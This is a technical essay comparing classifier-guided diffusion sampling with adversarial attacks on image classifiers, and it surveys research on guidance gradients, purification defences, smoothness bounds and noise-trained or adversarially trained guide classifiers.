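A small change to an image can be enough to make a classifier favour a chosen label. This is easiest to see in a linear classifier, which Goodfellow and his co-authors used to explain adversarial examples. Suppose there are two labels, "hen" and "dog", and the log-odds of "hen" are a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The image has 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, so there are 150,528 values, each between 0 and 1. Every weight is either $+0.01$ or $-0.01$, and the classifier initially gives "hen" a probability of 50%.

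Now raise each value by 1/255 where its weight is positive and lower it by 1/255 where its weight is negative. This is one brightness step in an ordinary image file, too small to see. The log-odds rise by

$$150{,}528\times 0.01\times\tfrac{1}{255}\approx 5.9,$$

which takes the probability of "hen" from 50% to 99.7%. If the signs are random instead, the typical change is only $\sqrt{150{,}528}\times 0.01/255\approx 0.015$, and the probability moves by less than half a percentage point. Even plainly visible Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1 or about 25 brightness steps, typically moves the log-odds by only 0.39.

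A sampler can spread the same push over 250 steps. Each step then moves every value by 1/63,750 and raises the log-odds by 0.024. The steps all push in the same direction, so their effects again add up to 5.9, whereas 250 random changes of that size would typically add up to about 0.001. The noise remaining in the sample late in the process does little to hide the push, because hardly any of it lies along the weights. Only the score term could stop the push, if the denoiser detected the pattern as something not found in photographs and removed it between steps.

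The log-odds rise by 5.9 whatever the weights look like. The push adds a very faint hen to the image if the weights trace a hen's outline and plumage, and faint static if they look like static. In the second case the gradient is adversarial, because it raises the classifier's confidence without adding features of the class. The log-odds also keep growing as the image is pushed further. Ten brightness steps per value raise them by 59, so the classifier is most confident about images far from its training data, as with the fooling images.

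As in the two-Gaussian example, the gradient of the log-probability shrinks as the classifier grows confident. Here the gradient is the weight vector multiplied by $1-p(\text{hen}\mid x)$, so at 99.7% it is less than a hundredth of its size at 50%. This doesn't affect PGD, which uses only the signs of the gradient's components. Classifier guidance uses the gradient at its actual size, so once faint static has made the classifier confident, the gradient is too small to do much toward drawing a hen. A larger guidance scale compensates for part of this loss. Deep networks are not linear, and the direction of their gradient can change sharply over short distances.

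### The three procedures compared

| | Targeted attack | Fooling image | Guided generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A photograph of another class | An average or random image | Pure noise |
| Limit on the change | Norm budget | None | None |
| Noise | None, or only at the start | None, or only at the start | Fresh noise at each step (none in DDIM) |
| Pull towards realistic images | None | None, or a weak pull to the average image | The diffusion model's score |
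| Classifier | The one under attack | The one under attack | A helper that the designer chooses or trains |
| Success | The classifier gives the target label, and a person still sees the original class | The classifier is confident, and a person sees nothing recognisable | A person sees the target class |

The largest difference is probably the starting point. An adversarial attack might start from a finished photograph of a dog, and no later step will turn a hint of a hen into a hen. Early in sampling, the picture could still become almost anything. A slight push towards a hen-like layout changes the next noisy sample and therefore the diffusion model's next prediction, so the following steps can build on the hint. The same gradient can therefore change the picture greatly if applied early in sampling, but imperceptibly if applied at the end.

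The norm budget and the score both restrict what the classifier's gradient can do to an image, but in different ways. The budget limits how far the image can move from one particular photograph. It allows faint static but rules out a real hen, which differs from the dog in nearly every pixel. The score doesn't depend on the distance from any one picture, so it permits the hen. It should also oppose the static, but only to the extent that the diffusion model has learned that photographs don't contain it.

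Classifier guidance also works with DDIM, which can sample without adding noise, so randomness during sampling isn't what distinguishes guidance from an adversarial attack. Nguyen and colleagues added noise mainly for variety, because an earlier version of their method, with neither noise nor a learned model of the codes, tended to produce the same picture from different starting points.

An attacker must use the target classifier as it is, while the designer of a guided sampler can train one for the purpose, as Dhariwal and Nichol did with noisy images. The attacker and the designer also have different goals. If the classifier labels an image "hen" but a person sees a dog, the attack has succeeded and the guidance has failed.

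### Two early statements about guidance and attacks

Ho and Salimans wrote in 2022 that classifier-guided sampling can be interpreted as an attempt to confuse an image classifier with a gradient-based adversarial attack. They based this interpretation on the formula and didn't test whether guided samples fool the classifier that guides them. They worried that the samples might score well on FID and the Inception Score because both metrics rely on a classifier. They also noted that guidance resembles GAN training, in which a generator follows the gradient of a network that evaluates its images.

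Their answer was to remove the classifier. Classifier-free guidance trains one diffusion model to predict noise both with the label and without it, and samples with

$$\tilde\epsilon=(1+w)\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,y)-w\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t),$$

where $w$ sets the strength. If both predictions were exact, their difference would be proportional to the gradient of an implicit classifier, $p(x_t\mid y)/p(x_t)$, and the method would be classifier guidance under another name. Learned predictions are never exact, and the difference between two network outputs is in general not the gradient of any function. An attack climbs a classifier's output, and here there need not be any output to climb. Ho and Salimans obtained a trade-off between FID and Inception Score similar to that of classifier guidance. This shows that a sampler can produce the trade-off without attacking a classifier. It leaves open how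 much of the effect in classifier guidance itself is adversarial.

Dhariwal and Nichol's earlier remark that a tenfold scale produced no adversarial examples suggests the opposite, but their samples at scale 1 complicate it. The noise-trained classifier gave those samples fairly good scores for the intended classes, even though they did not look like those classes. Such images come close to the definition of an adversarial example, and they appeared at the lower scale.

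This is the opposite of what the attack reading suggests, since a stronger attack should fool the classifier more. A possible explanation is that the picture is still undetermined early in sampling. At a low scale, the diffusion model largely determines the picture, and the classifier's gradient can only adjust it. At a high scale, the gradient influences the picture while it is still forming. Dhariwal and Nichol did not test this explanation, and the unguided model was weak enough that some of the samples at scale 1 may have been poor images with no recognizable object. They judged the samples by eye and by the usual quality scores. Labelling the same images with an unrelated classifier would have been a more direct test. Their statement is good evidence that a strong gradient from a noise-trained classifier can produce real objects, but it provides little evidence about other classifiers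 or about faint patterns that may lie on top of those objects.

### Guidance towards a wrong label

The resemblance also works in the other direction, and some researchers use guidance to test image classifiers. Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023), in *AdvDiff*, generate a picture of one class while guiding it towards the label of another. The score comes from a diffusion model that receives the true label $y$, say "mushroom". After each denoising step, the sampler adds

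$$\sigma_t^2\,s\,\nabla_{x_{t-1}}\log p_f(y_a\mid x_{t-1}),$$

where $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the step, $f$ is the classifier under test and $y_a$ is the wrong label. This is the shift of ordinary classifier guidance, with an ordinary clean-image classifier as the guide. The two terms now pull towards different classes, and the test succeeds if a person sees a mushroom and the classifier reports $y_a$. The method also feeds the classifier's gradient at the finished image back into the starting noise and runs the sampler again, five times in all on ImageNet.

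ResNet-50, a widely used ImageNet classifier, mislabelled 99.8% of the images. An adversarially trained classifier mislabelled 92.4%. Such training gives more protection against small changes to a photograph, and AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks of that kind, succeeded in 56.2% of cases. The images remained fairly good, although extremely large scales made them unrealistic. Adversarial guidance raised FID from 12.3 to 16.2 and lowered precision from 0.94 to 0.90. Much of the effect was specific to ResNet-50. ResNet-152, a deeper relative, mislabelled 20.5% of the images, and Inception-v3 mislabelled only 14.9%.

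Dai and colleagues mention a likely reason, which is that a classifier trained on clean images cannot classify very noisy samples, so its gradient does little to guide the early steps of sampling. By the time the gradient becomes useful, the image already contains the mushroom, and the sampler is in nearly the same position as an attacker altering a finished photograph.

Collins, French and colleagues (2025) make this criticism directly in *NatADiff*. The images they generated with and without plain adversarial guidance were almost the same, differing only by an ordinary small perturbation. They wanted errors more like those classifiers make on untouched photographs. For instance, a classifier that has learned to associate sharks with open water may fail on a shark lying on sand. They therefore began the guidance earlier, at step 700 of 1,000 (counting down) instead of step 200, and gave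 the classifier the clean-image estimate instead of the noisy sample. They also averaged the classifier's output over transformed copies of the image, because rotating or cropping an image tends to spoil small perturbations. Part of the score term followed a text prompt that named both classes.

With ResNet-50 as the guide and a random wrong label as the target, eight other classifiers mislabelled 52% of these images on average, compared with 31% for plain adversarial guidance and 7% for PGD. The method adds visible features of the wrong class, which also affect other classifiers. Because the method changes several things at once, the comparison does not isolate the effect of starting earlier.

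Collins and colleagues then varied the guidance strength, with 50 images for each setting. These are the results with ResNet-50 as the guide:

| Guidance strength | Mislabelled by ResNet-50 | Mislabelled by eight other classifiers (average) | FID | Inception Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38% | 33% | 233.5 | 4.4 |
| 50 | 62% | 40% | 242.4 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 86% | 47% | 266.5 | 4.5 |
| 200 | 96% | 63% | 319.0 | 4.7 |

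Collins and colleagues conclude that guidance towards a wrong label follows the same pattern as ordinary guidance, in which greater strength increases agreement with the label and reduces diversity. The rise in the success rate is far too large to be chance. At strength 20, however, ResNet-50 made barely more mistakes than classifiers whose gradients were not used, so many of those errors probably have little to do with its gradient. The loss of diversity is much less certain. They infer it from the rising FID, but FID is usually computed from 50,000 images, and it also rises when image quality falls. With a large transformer classifier, ViT-H, as the guide, the Inception Score fell from 3.9 at the lowest strength to 2.9 at the highest, which they take as a sign that the samples had left the data manifold.

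They also increased the weight of the prompt that names both classes. Some pictures then showed both objects, and others showed only the target class. A person would agree with the classifier about these last pictures, so the attack had become plain generation of the target class. The success rate still kept rising, to 98.5% for ResNet-50, because any label other than the original class counts as a success, whatever the picture shows.

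### Whether the denoiser removes adversarial patterns

During guided sampling, a denoiser processes the image between one push and the next. If it reliably erased adversarial patterns, only pushes that add real features would accumulate. Research on defending classifiers has studied a closely related idea called purification. DiffPure (Nie et al., 2022) takes an image that may have been attacked and adds enough noise to mask small changes while leaving the subject intact. A diffusion model then removes the noise, and the classifier labels the result. The diffusion model is meant to return the image to the data manifold without the adversarial pattern.

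Purification works fairly well against attacks that aren't designed to get past it. In tests that Dai and colleagues ran on ResNet-50, DiffPure cut AutoAttack's success rate from 95.1% to 22.2%. It was less effective against images from a guided sampler. AdvDiff's success rate fell from 99.8% to 41.6%, and the rate for a version that accepts any wrong label fell from 99.5% to 75.2%. One possible reason is that the many rounds of denoising during sampling had already removed the easily removable patterns that the gradient added. Another is that some of these images contain visible features of other classes, which purification isn't designed to remove.

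Kassis, Hengartner and Yu reject the purification claim itself in *DiffBreak* (NeurIPS 2025). Because the denoiser is also a neural network, an attacker can compute a gradient through both the purifier and the classifier. They argue that this gradient acts mainly on the diffusion model. The model's weights stay the same, but the altered input leads it to produce an image that the classifier gets wrong. In their account, earlier studies overestimated the defence because they computed these gradients incorrectly and judged each attacked image by a single random purification. After they corrected both problems, the defence handled fewer than 17.19% of images correctly. Taking a majority vote over many purified copies restored some protection, but a different kind of perturbation reduced it to about zero.

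These experiments attacked existing images, so they don't measure what happens during guided generation, but they suggest that it matters how the guidance gradient is computed. Dhariwal and Nichol computed it at the noisy sample, without passing through the denoiser, so nothing in the calculation favours patterns that denoising would leave in place. Methods that apply the classifier to the clean-image estimate, as Collins and colleagues do, send the gradient back through the denoiser. This gradient favours changes that still affect the classifier after a denoising step, whether they are a hen's comb and feathers or a pattern that only the classifier responds to.

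## Why an accurate classifier can give misleading gradients

Cross-entropy training fits a classifier's probabilities to the labels. The loss does not include the slope of those probabilities, which is how they change when the image changes slightly, but guidance depends on that slope. Two classifiers can therefore assign almost the same probability of "hen" to every image and still steer a sampler in different directions.

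### A ripple in the probability

Take the "plus" class of the two-Gaussian example and multiply its true probability by a fast, shallow wave:

$$\hat p(+\mid x)=p(+\mid x)\left(1+\frac{\sin(nx)}{n}\right).$$

(The wave has to stop where $p$ is very close to 1, or the probability would exceed 1.) At $n=1000$ the bracket lies between 0.999 and 1.001, so the probability is off by at most 0.1%. Every point keeps its label, so the accuracy does not change at all. The slope of the logarithm, however, becomes

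$$\frac{d}{dx}\log\hat p(+\mid x)=\frac{d}{dx}\log p(+\mid x)+\frac{\cos(nx)}{1+\sin(nx)/n},$$

and the last term swings between about $-1$ and $+1$. The wave is only $1/n$ high, but it rises and falls $n$ times as fast as an ordinary sine, and in the slope the two factors cancel. Near $x=0.5$ the true slope is 0.538, while the altered classifier's slope ranges from about $-0.46$ to 1.54. Two samples 0.003 apart can get pushes in opposite directions.

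In *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026) proved that almost every classification problem allows such a ripple. They measure probability error as the KL divergence between the true label probabilities and the classifier's, averaged over the samples. The expected cross-entropy loss is this KL error plus a constant that doesn't depend on the classifier, so training that lowers one lowers the other. They measure guidance error as the squared length of the difference between the true gradient and the classifier's, averaged over members of the target class. If the true probability is differentiable and the label is uncertain for some members of the class, there is a sequence of classifiers whose KL error shrinks to zero while the guidance error does not. The noisy samples of a diffusion model easily meet the second condition because noise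 makes their labels uncertain.

The proof adds a ripple of height $\delta_n$ along one coordinate and rescales the probabilities of the other labels so that the total stays 1. The slope error is then about $n\delta_n$. If the height is $1/n$, it shrinks to zero as $n$ grows and the ripple gets finer, but the slope error stays constant. A height of $1/\sqrt n$ also shrinks to zero, but the squared slope error grows in proportion to $n$.

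Sahu and colleagues simulated both cases in 50 dimensions, with Gaussian inputs and a true probability that ranged from 0.2 to 0.8:

| Height of the ripple | KL error, $n=10$ | KL error, $n=1000$ | Guidance error, $n=10$ | Guidance error, $n=1000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1/n$ | 0.002 | 0.0000002 | 0.343 | 0.343 |
| $1/\sqrt n$ | 0.02 | 0.002 | 4 | 300 |

The value 0.343 follows from the construction, because the ripple covers about 68% of the target class and the square of a cosine averages one half. The KL error should be proportional to the square of the ripple's height, which would make the last KL figure about 0.0002 instead of the paper's 0.002. The smaller figure would make the gap between the two kinds of error even wider.

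This simulation measured only gradients, and a large guidance error does not always ruin the samples. Langevin dynamics with very small steps samples from the density whose score it follows. With the ripple of height $1/n$ at $n=1000$, that density differs from the correct one by roughly 0.1%. The noise carries the sample across many ripples, and their pushes cancel. Plain gradient ascent has no noise to carry it across the ripples. If it started at $x=0.5$ and followed the guided score in tiny steps, it would stop within 0.007, at the first point where the ripple cancels the rest of the slope.

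### Changing the gradient without changing the loss

*Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that a classifier's input gradients can change arbitrarily while its loss and accuracy stay the same. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the softmax probabilities. That number can differ between images, so it can be any function $g(x)$. The gradient of each logit then changes by $\nabla g$, which can be anything. People often use logit gradients to see which pixels matter to a classifier, but these gradients may reflect $g$ instead of how the pixels affect its predictions.

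Kawar and colleagues apply the result to guidance and conclude that "training is oblivious to arbitrary changes in model gradients". This conclusion is too strong for guidance, which follows the gradient of the log-probability instead of the logit. The log-probability gradient is the target label's logit gradient minus the probability-weighted average of all the logit gradients. Adding $g$ to every logit adds $\nabla g$ to both terms, so it cancels. It would still affect a sampler that followed the gradient of the raw logit.

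In an appendix, Srinivas and Fleuret apply the ripple argument to the log-probability as well. Adding $\epsilon\sin(mx)$ to the loss changes it by at most $\epsilon$, but can change the gradient with respect to each input by up to $m\epsilon$. The gradient used for guidance therefore can't change unless the loss does, but the change in the loss can be arbitrarily small.

Gradients can also mislead without fluctuating between nearby inputs. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) gives the example of a bank that scores loan applicants with a weight of 0.9 on gender and 0.1 on income. The bank then adds a third input, the taxes each applicant has paid, which are always 40% of income. For every real applicant, 0.4 times income minus taxes is zero, so the bank can add 1,000 times this quantity to the score without changing any decision. The weights,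 which make up the gradient, are now 0.9 for gender, 400.1 for income and $-1000$ for taxes, so the gradient points almost entirely in a direction in which no two applicants differ.

Images offer far more room for this, because the data manifold has many fewer dimensions than there are pixel values. Anders and colleagues prove that for any classifier, there is another with the same output everywhere on the manifold and almost any gradient you choose. If the manifold has $d$ dimensions in a space of $D$, the mean squared mismatch with the chosen gradient is at most $d/D$, once the gradients are suitably scaled. They also trained neural networks to produce chosen gradients while keeping nearly the same outputs on test images. Ordinary training doesn't target particular gradients, so the proof shows only that the loss on clean images doesn't prevent misleading ones. Training on noisy images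 removes some of this freedom, because noise moves the images off the manifold in every direction, and a wrong slope there raises the loss.

An experiment by Srinivas and Fleuret gives some idea of how much gradients vary between real networks of similar accuracy. They read each logit as the log-density of images of that class, up to a constant, so that its gradient plays the part of a score. They then trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 in four ways. One version added score matching, which pulls the logit gradients towards the true score, and another added a penalty that does the reverse. A third penalised large gradients. Starting from random inputs, they followed each network's logit gradient uphill and had a separately trained classifier label the results:

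| Training | Accuracy on test images | Generated images given the intended label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.0% | 59.5% |
| With score matching | 72.2% | 72.8% |
| With a penalty on gradient size | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| With the reverse of score matching | 74.9% | 16.4% |

None of the generated images were realistic, but the least accurate network had much more useful gradients than the most accurate one. Since the experiment used logit gradients, part of this difference may come from the shared function $g$, which has no effect on guidance.

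Even a gradient that points the right way can be too small to help, as with the linear classifier once it was confident of "hen". Srinivas and Fleuret note that random errors from training can then outweigh the real signal. Kawar and colleagues point out that each training image comes with one label and no probabilities, so training encourages such confidence by pushing the classifier's output for that label towards 1. Javid, Bagheri and González-Prelcic (2025), in *Enhancing Diffusion Model Guidance through Calibration and Regularization*, report that overconfidence in the early denoising steps makes the guidance gradient vanish. They fine-tuned the classifier with an extra loss that brings its confidence closer to its actual accuracy, but FID improved by only about 3%. The extra loss still constrains only the probabilities, not their slope.

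### When a small probability error guarantees a small gradient error

The ripple $h\sin(nx)$ has a maximum slope of $hn$ and a maximum curvature of $hn^2$, so the square of its maximum slope equals its height times its maximum curvature. A low ripple can be steep only if it curves sharply. If the curvature is bounded, a small error in the probabilities means the error in the slope is also small.

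Sahu and colleagues turn this into a theorem about diffusion models. The data must lie in a bounded region, as pixel values do, and the target label must occur with some probability $P(y)>0$. The classifier's probability must be twice continuously differentiable, with limits on the gradient and curvature of its logarithm. The true probabilities meet these limits automatically, because added noise smooths them. If the KL error at step $t$ is then at most $\varepsilon^2$, with $\varepsilon$ no larger than $P(y)/\sqrt2$, the theorem gives

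$$\text{guidance error}\;\le\;\frac{C\,\varepsilon}{(1-\alpha_t)\,P(y)}\,\big(d+\text{logarithmic terms}\big),$$

where $d$ is now the number of pixel values and $C$ is a constant. For the proof, they integrate by parts, which turns the average squared slope error into an average of the log-probability error multiplied by terms in the gradient and curvature. A KL error of $\varepsilon^2$ means a log-probability error of about $\varepsilon$, and the limits keep the other terms under control.

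The guidance error thus shrinks more slowly than the loss, and the KL error must fall a hundredfold to make the bound ten times smaller. The factor $d$ matters less than it may seem, because the guidance error is a total over all pixel values, and the error per value is of order $\varepsilon$. The noise variance $1-\alpha_t$ approaches zero at the end of sampling, so the guarantee weakens as the samples approach the manifold. This fits the loan example, in which the altered score was perfectly smooth and its slope was unconstrained only because there was no data off the manifold.

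The guarantee is mostly of theoretical interest for ImageNet. With 1,000 equally common labels, $\varepsilon$ must be below about 0.0007, which means a KL error below 0.0000005. Nobody can check whether a classifier meets this limit on photographs, because their true label probabilities are unknown.

Sahu and colleagues also prove that no better dependence on $\varepsilon$ is possible under the same conditions. In their example, a coin flip decides the label independently of the image, so the correct gradient is zero everywhere. The classifier's log-odds are $2\varepsilon\sin(x/\sqrt\varepsilon)$. Their amplitude is proportional to $\varepsilon$ and their curvature stays bounded as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so the classifier meets the conditions. The KL error is of order $\varepsilon^2$ and the squared gradient error is of order $\varepsilon$, as in the bound.

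A further theorem bounds the KL divergence between the sampler's output and that of an ideal sampler with exact gradients. In this bound, the guidance error is multiplied by the square of the guidance scale, so the same error contributes a hundred times as much at scale 10 as at scale 1. The bound is also divided by $P(y)$ raised to the power of the scale. For one of 1,000 equally common labels at scale 10, this multiplies the bound by $10^{30}$, so it gives no useful guarantee at the large scales that unconditional ImageNet models need.

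Three experiments test the role of smoothness. In the 50-dimensional simulation, Sahu and colleagues compared ripples of height $1/n^2$, $1/n$, $1/\sqrt n$ and $1/n^{1/4}$ at matched levels of KL error. The KL error depends almost entirely on the height, so matching the error leaves the ripples' speed as the main difference. Guidance error was smallest for the slowest ripples and much larger for the fastest.

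In another simulation, they drew between 200 and 5,000 samples from a mixture of two Gaussians, fitted a two-Gaussian mixture to them, and used the fitted model as the classifier. The KL error and the guidance error both fell as the sample size grew. This was an easy test, because the fitted model had the same form as the true distribution.

The test on MNIST is closer to practice. Sahu and colleagues trained two networks on noisy digits, identical except for their activation functions, the nonlinear functions applied inside each layer. One used the smooth functions GELU and tanh, and the other used ReLU and Hardtanh, which have sharp corners. The smooth network had an accuracy of 86.7% and a loss of 0.4013, compared with 86.1% and 0.4018 for the other, but its gradients and curvature were much smaller. When each network guided a diffusion model, an independent classifier recognised more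 of the smooth network's digits as the intended ones. Because the losses were nearly equal, better probabilities are unlikely to explain the difference, although one pair of networks on handwritten digits is a narrow basis for advice about photographs.

Sahu and colleagues acknowledge that typical deep networks may not satisfy the limits on gradient and curvature. Networks with ReLU activations, for example, are not twice differentiable. Researchers therefore need to measure whether a given network is smooth enough, as *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers* (2025) does by comparing a classifier's gradients at neighbouring time steps.

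### Features that a class shares with others

An exact gradient can still reduce the variety of the samples, because a classifier's gradient contains only what distinguishes one class from the rest. Suppose a classifier gives an unfinished picture a probability of 40% for "Brittany spaniel" and 30% each for the English and the Welsh springer spaniel. In the formula for the log-probability gradient, a feature that raises all three logits by 1 contributes $1-(0.4+0.3+0.3)=0$. An orange-and-white coat that raises only the Brittany logit by 1 contributes $1-0.4=0.6$. A running pose that raises the Brittany logit by 1 and the other two by 1.2 contributes $1-(0.4+0.36+0.36)=-0.12$, so following the gradient suppresses the pose, even if many photographs of Brittany spaniels show it.

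At a guidance scale of 1, this is what Bayes' rule requires. The diffusion model's score accounts for running dogs and everything else that makes a picture realistic, and the classifier only shifts the balance between breeds. A scale of 10 multiplies the classifier's gradient by 10 but leaves the score unchanged, so the push on the coat becomes 6 and the push on the pose becomes $-1.2$. *Theoretical Insights for Diffusion Guidance* proves that guidance causes the same kind of loss of diversity for Gaussian mixtures. Its analysis assumes exact gradients, so a smoother classifier would not prevent the loss.

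In *Rethinking Conditional Diffusion Sampling with Progressive Guidance*, Dinh, Liu and Xu (2023) found that ordinary classifier guidance on ImageNet produced mostly front-facing faces for Brittany spaniels, while photographs of the breed show more varied poses and backgrounds. For other breeds, the samples favoured a stretching pose or green grass. Dinh and colleagues argue that raising the probability of one class lowers the others, because the probabilities must total 1, and that this suppresses features the classes share. They attribute some adversarial-looking samples to the same mechanism. For example, they argue that one picture meant to be a leopard had no proper face because guidance suppressed features that leopards share with tigers.

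Their remedy, progressive guidance, replaces the gradient for one class with a weighted sum over all classes. The shift in each sampling step becomes

$$s\,\Sigma_t\sum_i\lambda_i\,\nabla_{x_t}\log p(y_i\mid x_t),$$

where the weights $\lambda_i$ add up to 1 and the target class has the largest. Written in logits, the sum equals $\sum_i(\lambda_i-p(y_i\mid x_t))\,\nabla_{x_t} l_i(x_t)$. The push for each class therefore disappears once the classifier's probability for it matches its weight. Ordinary guidance gives the target a weight of 1 and keeps pushing towards complete certainty.

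To set the starting weights, Dinh and colleagues had ChatGPT write a description of each class and used CLIP, a network that turns texts and images into comparable lists of numbers, to compare them. Classes with descriptions more similar to the target's get larger weights. At every sampling step, the target's weight grows by a fixed fraction $\gamma$ of its distance from 1, and the other weights shrink. In the leopard example, the weights began at 0.0022 for "leopard", 0.0016 for "tiger" and 0.0014 for "panther", with the rest spread over the other classes. The leopard's weight was 0.36 halfway through and 0.99 by the end. The early pictures had clear tiger features, which were later replaced by leopard features.

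The measured effect on quality is clearer than the effect on variety:

| Diffusion model on ImageNet | Guidance | FID | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional, 64 by 64 | None | 9.95 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Unconditional, 64 by 64 | Ordinary | 6.40 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
| Unconditional, 64 by 64 | Progressive | 5.16 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Conditional, 256 by 256 | None | 10.94 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Conditional, 256 by 256 | Ordinary | 4.58 | 0.81 | 0.52 |
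| Conditional, 256 by 256 | Progressive | 4.53 | 0.85 | 0.49 |

In the small unconditional model, ordinary guidance lowered recall by 0.11, and progressive guidance recovered 0.02 of that. In the large conditional model, recall fell further. However, Dinh and colleagues show that recall drops more slowly with progressive guidance as the guidance scale rises, so the method helps most at high scales.

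Several ready-made classifiers, none of which had guided the sampler, labeled the finished images as a test for adversarial effects. With guidance scales set so that both methods had nearly the same FID on the conditional 256 by 256 model, progressive guidance raised the share of images that received the intended label from 79.7% to 85.0%. Fewer adversarial patterns could explain the rise, but so could pictures that are more typical of their class, and the lower recall in the table makes this a real possibility. Combined with a method that strengthens the gradient late in sampling, progressive guidance reached 86.6%, close to the 87.1% of classifier-free guidance at a similar FID.

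A comparison on the 64 by 64 model suggests that the method does more than hold back the classifier until later, even though its early weights are almost equal. With exactly equal starting weights and the same schedule, FID was 16.39, far worse than with ordinary guidance, so the choice of related classes matters. The speed of the schedule also matters. FID was 5.16 at $\gamma=0.04$ and 5.4 at 0.06, but 7.28 at 0.1 and 8.67 at 0.2, both worse than ordinary guidance. The method adds no measurable computing time. Generating 50,000 images at 256 by 256 took 341 GPU-hours with or without it, compared with 487 for classifier-free guidance.

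One kind of failure remained. In some runs, the diffusion model's score conflicted with the classifier's gradient and outweighed it, so the finished picture had no visible features of the requested class. The guiding classifier often did not assign these pictures to the requested class either, so they were not adversarial examples. Dinh and colleagues left this problem open.

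## Training the guiding classifier on noisy and attacked images

Researchers who train a classifier only to guide a diffusion model can choose its training images and loss to improve its gradient. Dhariwal and Nichol trained theirs on noisy images. Kawar and colleagues also added adversarial perturbations to the noisy images during training, and Chao and colleagues added a loss on the classifier's gradient.

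### Noisy images

Each training example is a labelled photograph mixed with noise, using the formula for $x_t$ at a random step $t$. The classifier receives $x_t$ and $t$ and is trained with a cross-entropy loss to predict the photograph's label. At high noise levels, many photographs could have produced the same $x_t$. The classifier then minimises its loss by giving "hen" a probability equal to the share of hens among those photographs, weighted by how likely each one is to be the source of $x_t$. This is the probability $p_t(y\mid x_t)$ that guidance needs.

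The gradient of the exact probability has a simple form. By Bayes' rule, it is the score of noisy hens minus the score of all noisy images, and each score depends on the average clean image behind $x_t$. The subtraction gives

$$\nabla_{x_t}\log p_t(y\mid x_t)=\frac{\sqrt{\alpha_t}}{1-\alpha_t}\Big(\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t,y]-\mathbb{E}[x_0\mid x_t]\Big).$$

The bracket is the average of all hen images that could have produced $x_t$ when noise was added, minus the average of all images that could have. Early in sampling, an exact classifier would therefore push the sample towards a blurred hen and away from a blurred image with no particular subject. This push would contain no static, because neither average does.

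Noise also limits how steep a loss can be. Take any loss $\ell(x)$ whose size never exceeds $C$, even one with sudden jumps, and replace its value at each point by the average over noisy copies of that point:

$$\hat\ell(x)=\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\ell(x+\sigma\epsilon)\big].$$

Two images much closer together than $\sigma$ have almost the same cloud of noisy copies, so their averages are almost equal. To turn this into a bound, one differentiates the Gaussian density instead of $\ell$, which gives

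$$\nabla\hat\ell(x)=\frac1\sigma\,\mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[\ell(x+\sigma\epsilon)\,\epsilon\big].$$

The component of $\epsilon$ along any single direction is a standard Gaussian variable, whose average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* proves that the slope of $\hat\ell$ is therefore at most $C\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$. For a cross-entropy loss, $C=10$ if the classifier never gives the correct label a probability below about 0.005%, and the slope is then at most about 80 at $\sigma=0.1$ and 8 at $\sigma=1$.

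The bound rises to about 800 at $\sigma=0.01$, so it offers little protection in the last, nearly clean steps. Averaging over such small noise also does little to smooth a ripple like the one in the previous section. It multiplies $\sin(nx)$, and its slope, by $e^{-n^2\sigma^2/2}$. With $n=50$, noise of $\sigma=0.1$ removes almost all of the ripple, while noise of $\sigma=0.01$ leaves 88% of it.

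A noise-trained classifier only approximates such an average. It receives one noisy copy at a time during training and evaluates a single $x_t$ during sampling. Its target, the exact $p_t(y\mid x_t)$, is smooth, but a network can closely approximate a smooth function and still fluctuate over small distances. The bound therefore explains why noise training should help, but does not guarantee that it helps a particular network.

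There is some visual evidence that it does. *Understanding and Improving Training-free Loss-based Diffusion Guidance* shows pictures made by taking 1,000 gradient steps from a random background, without a diffusion model. With a classifier trained on noisy images, the pictures resemble the two target birds, a cock and a goldfinch. With one trained on clean images they are unrecognisable, and with an adversarially trained one they are the most vivid.

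### Attacked images

Adversarial training includes the attack in the objective. In the form that Mądry and colleagues made standard, it solves

$$\min_\theta\sum_{(x,y)}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}L_\theta(x+\delta,y),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the classifier's weights and $\delta$ for a change within the norm budget $\varepsilon$. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. In practice, one runs a few steps of PGD on each training image, updates the weights on the attacked image with its original label, and repeats.

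If the budget is small and the loss is nearly linear within it, the worst change of Euclidean length $\varepsilon$ raises the loss by about $\varepsilon$ times the length of the input gradient. Adversarial training then acts like ordinary training with a penalty on long input gradients. For the linear hen-and-dog classifier with 150,528 weights, an attack of one brightness step per value lowered the log-odds by 5.9, however little information each pixel carried about hens. Adversarial training favors keeping such a weight only if the pixel's information reduces the loss by more than an attacker can raise it through that weight. This discourages weights that look like static, because each of them carries very little information.

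Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) recount in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* that Tsipras and colleagues noticed a side effect of adversarial training in 2019, when they found that people could recognise relevant features in the trained classifiers' input gradients. Santurkar and colleagues then used such a classifier to generate simple images by repeatedly following the gradient for a chosen class. Gradients with recognisable features are now called perceptually aligned. The usual test for them is to run a targeted attack with a very large budget and have people look for features of the target class in the resulting image.

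Attacks during training aren't necessary for the effect. In *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) used randomized smoothing, which averages a classifier's output over many noisy copies of the input. Their ResNet-50 had been trained on ImageNet photographs with Gaussian noise but without attacks. At each step of a targeted attack, they averaged the gradient over 20 noisy copies with $\sigma=0.5$. The attack could change an image by a Euclidean distance of up to 40, which is about 26 brightness steps per value if spread evenly over an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Attacking an ordinary network made the pictures look grainy, while attacking the smoothed network added coherent features of the target class.

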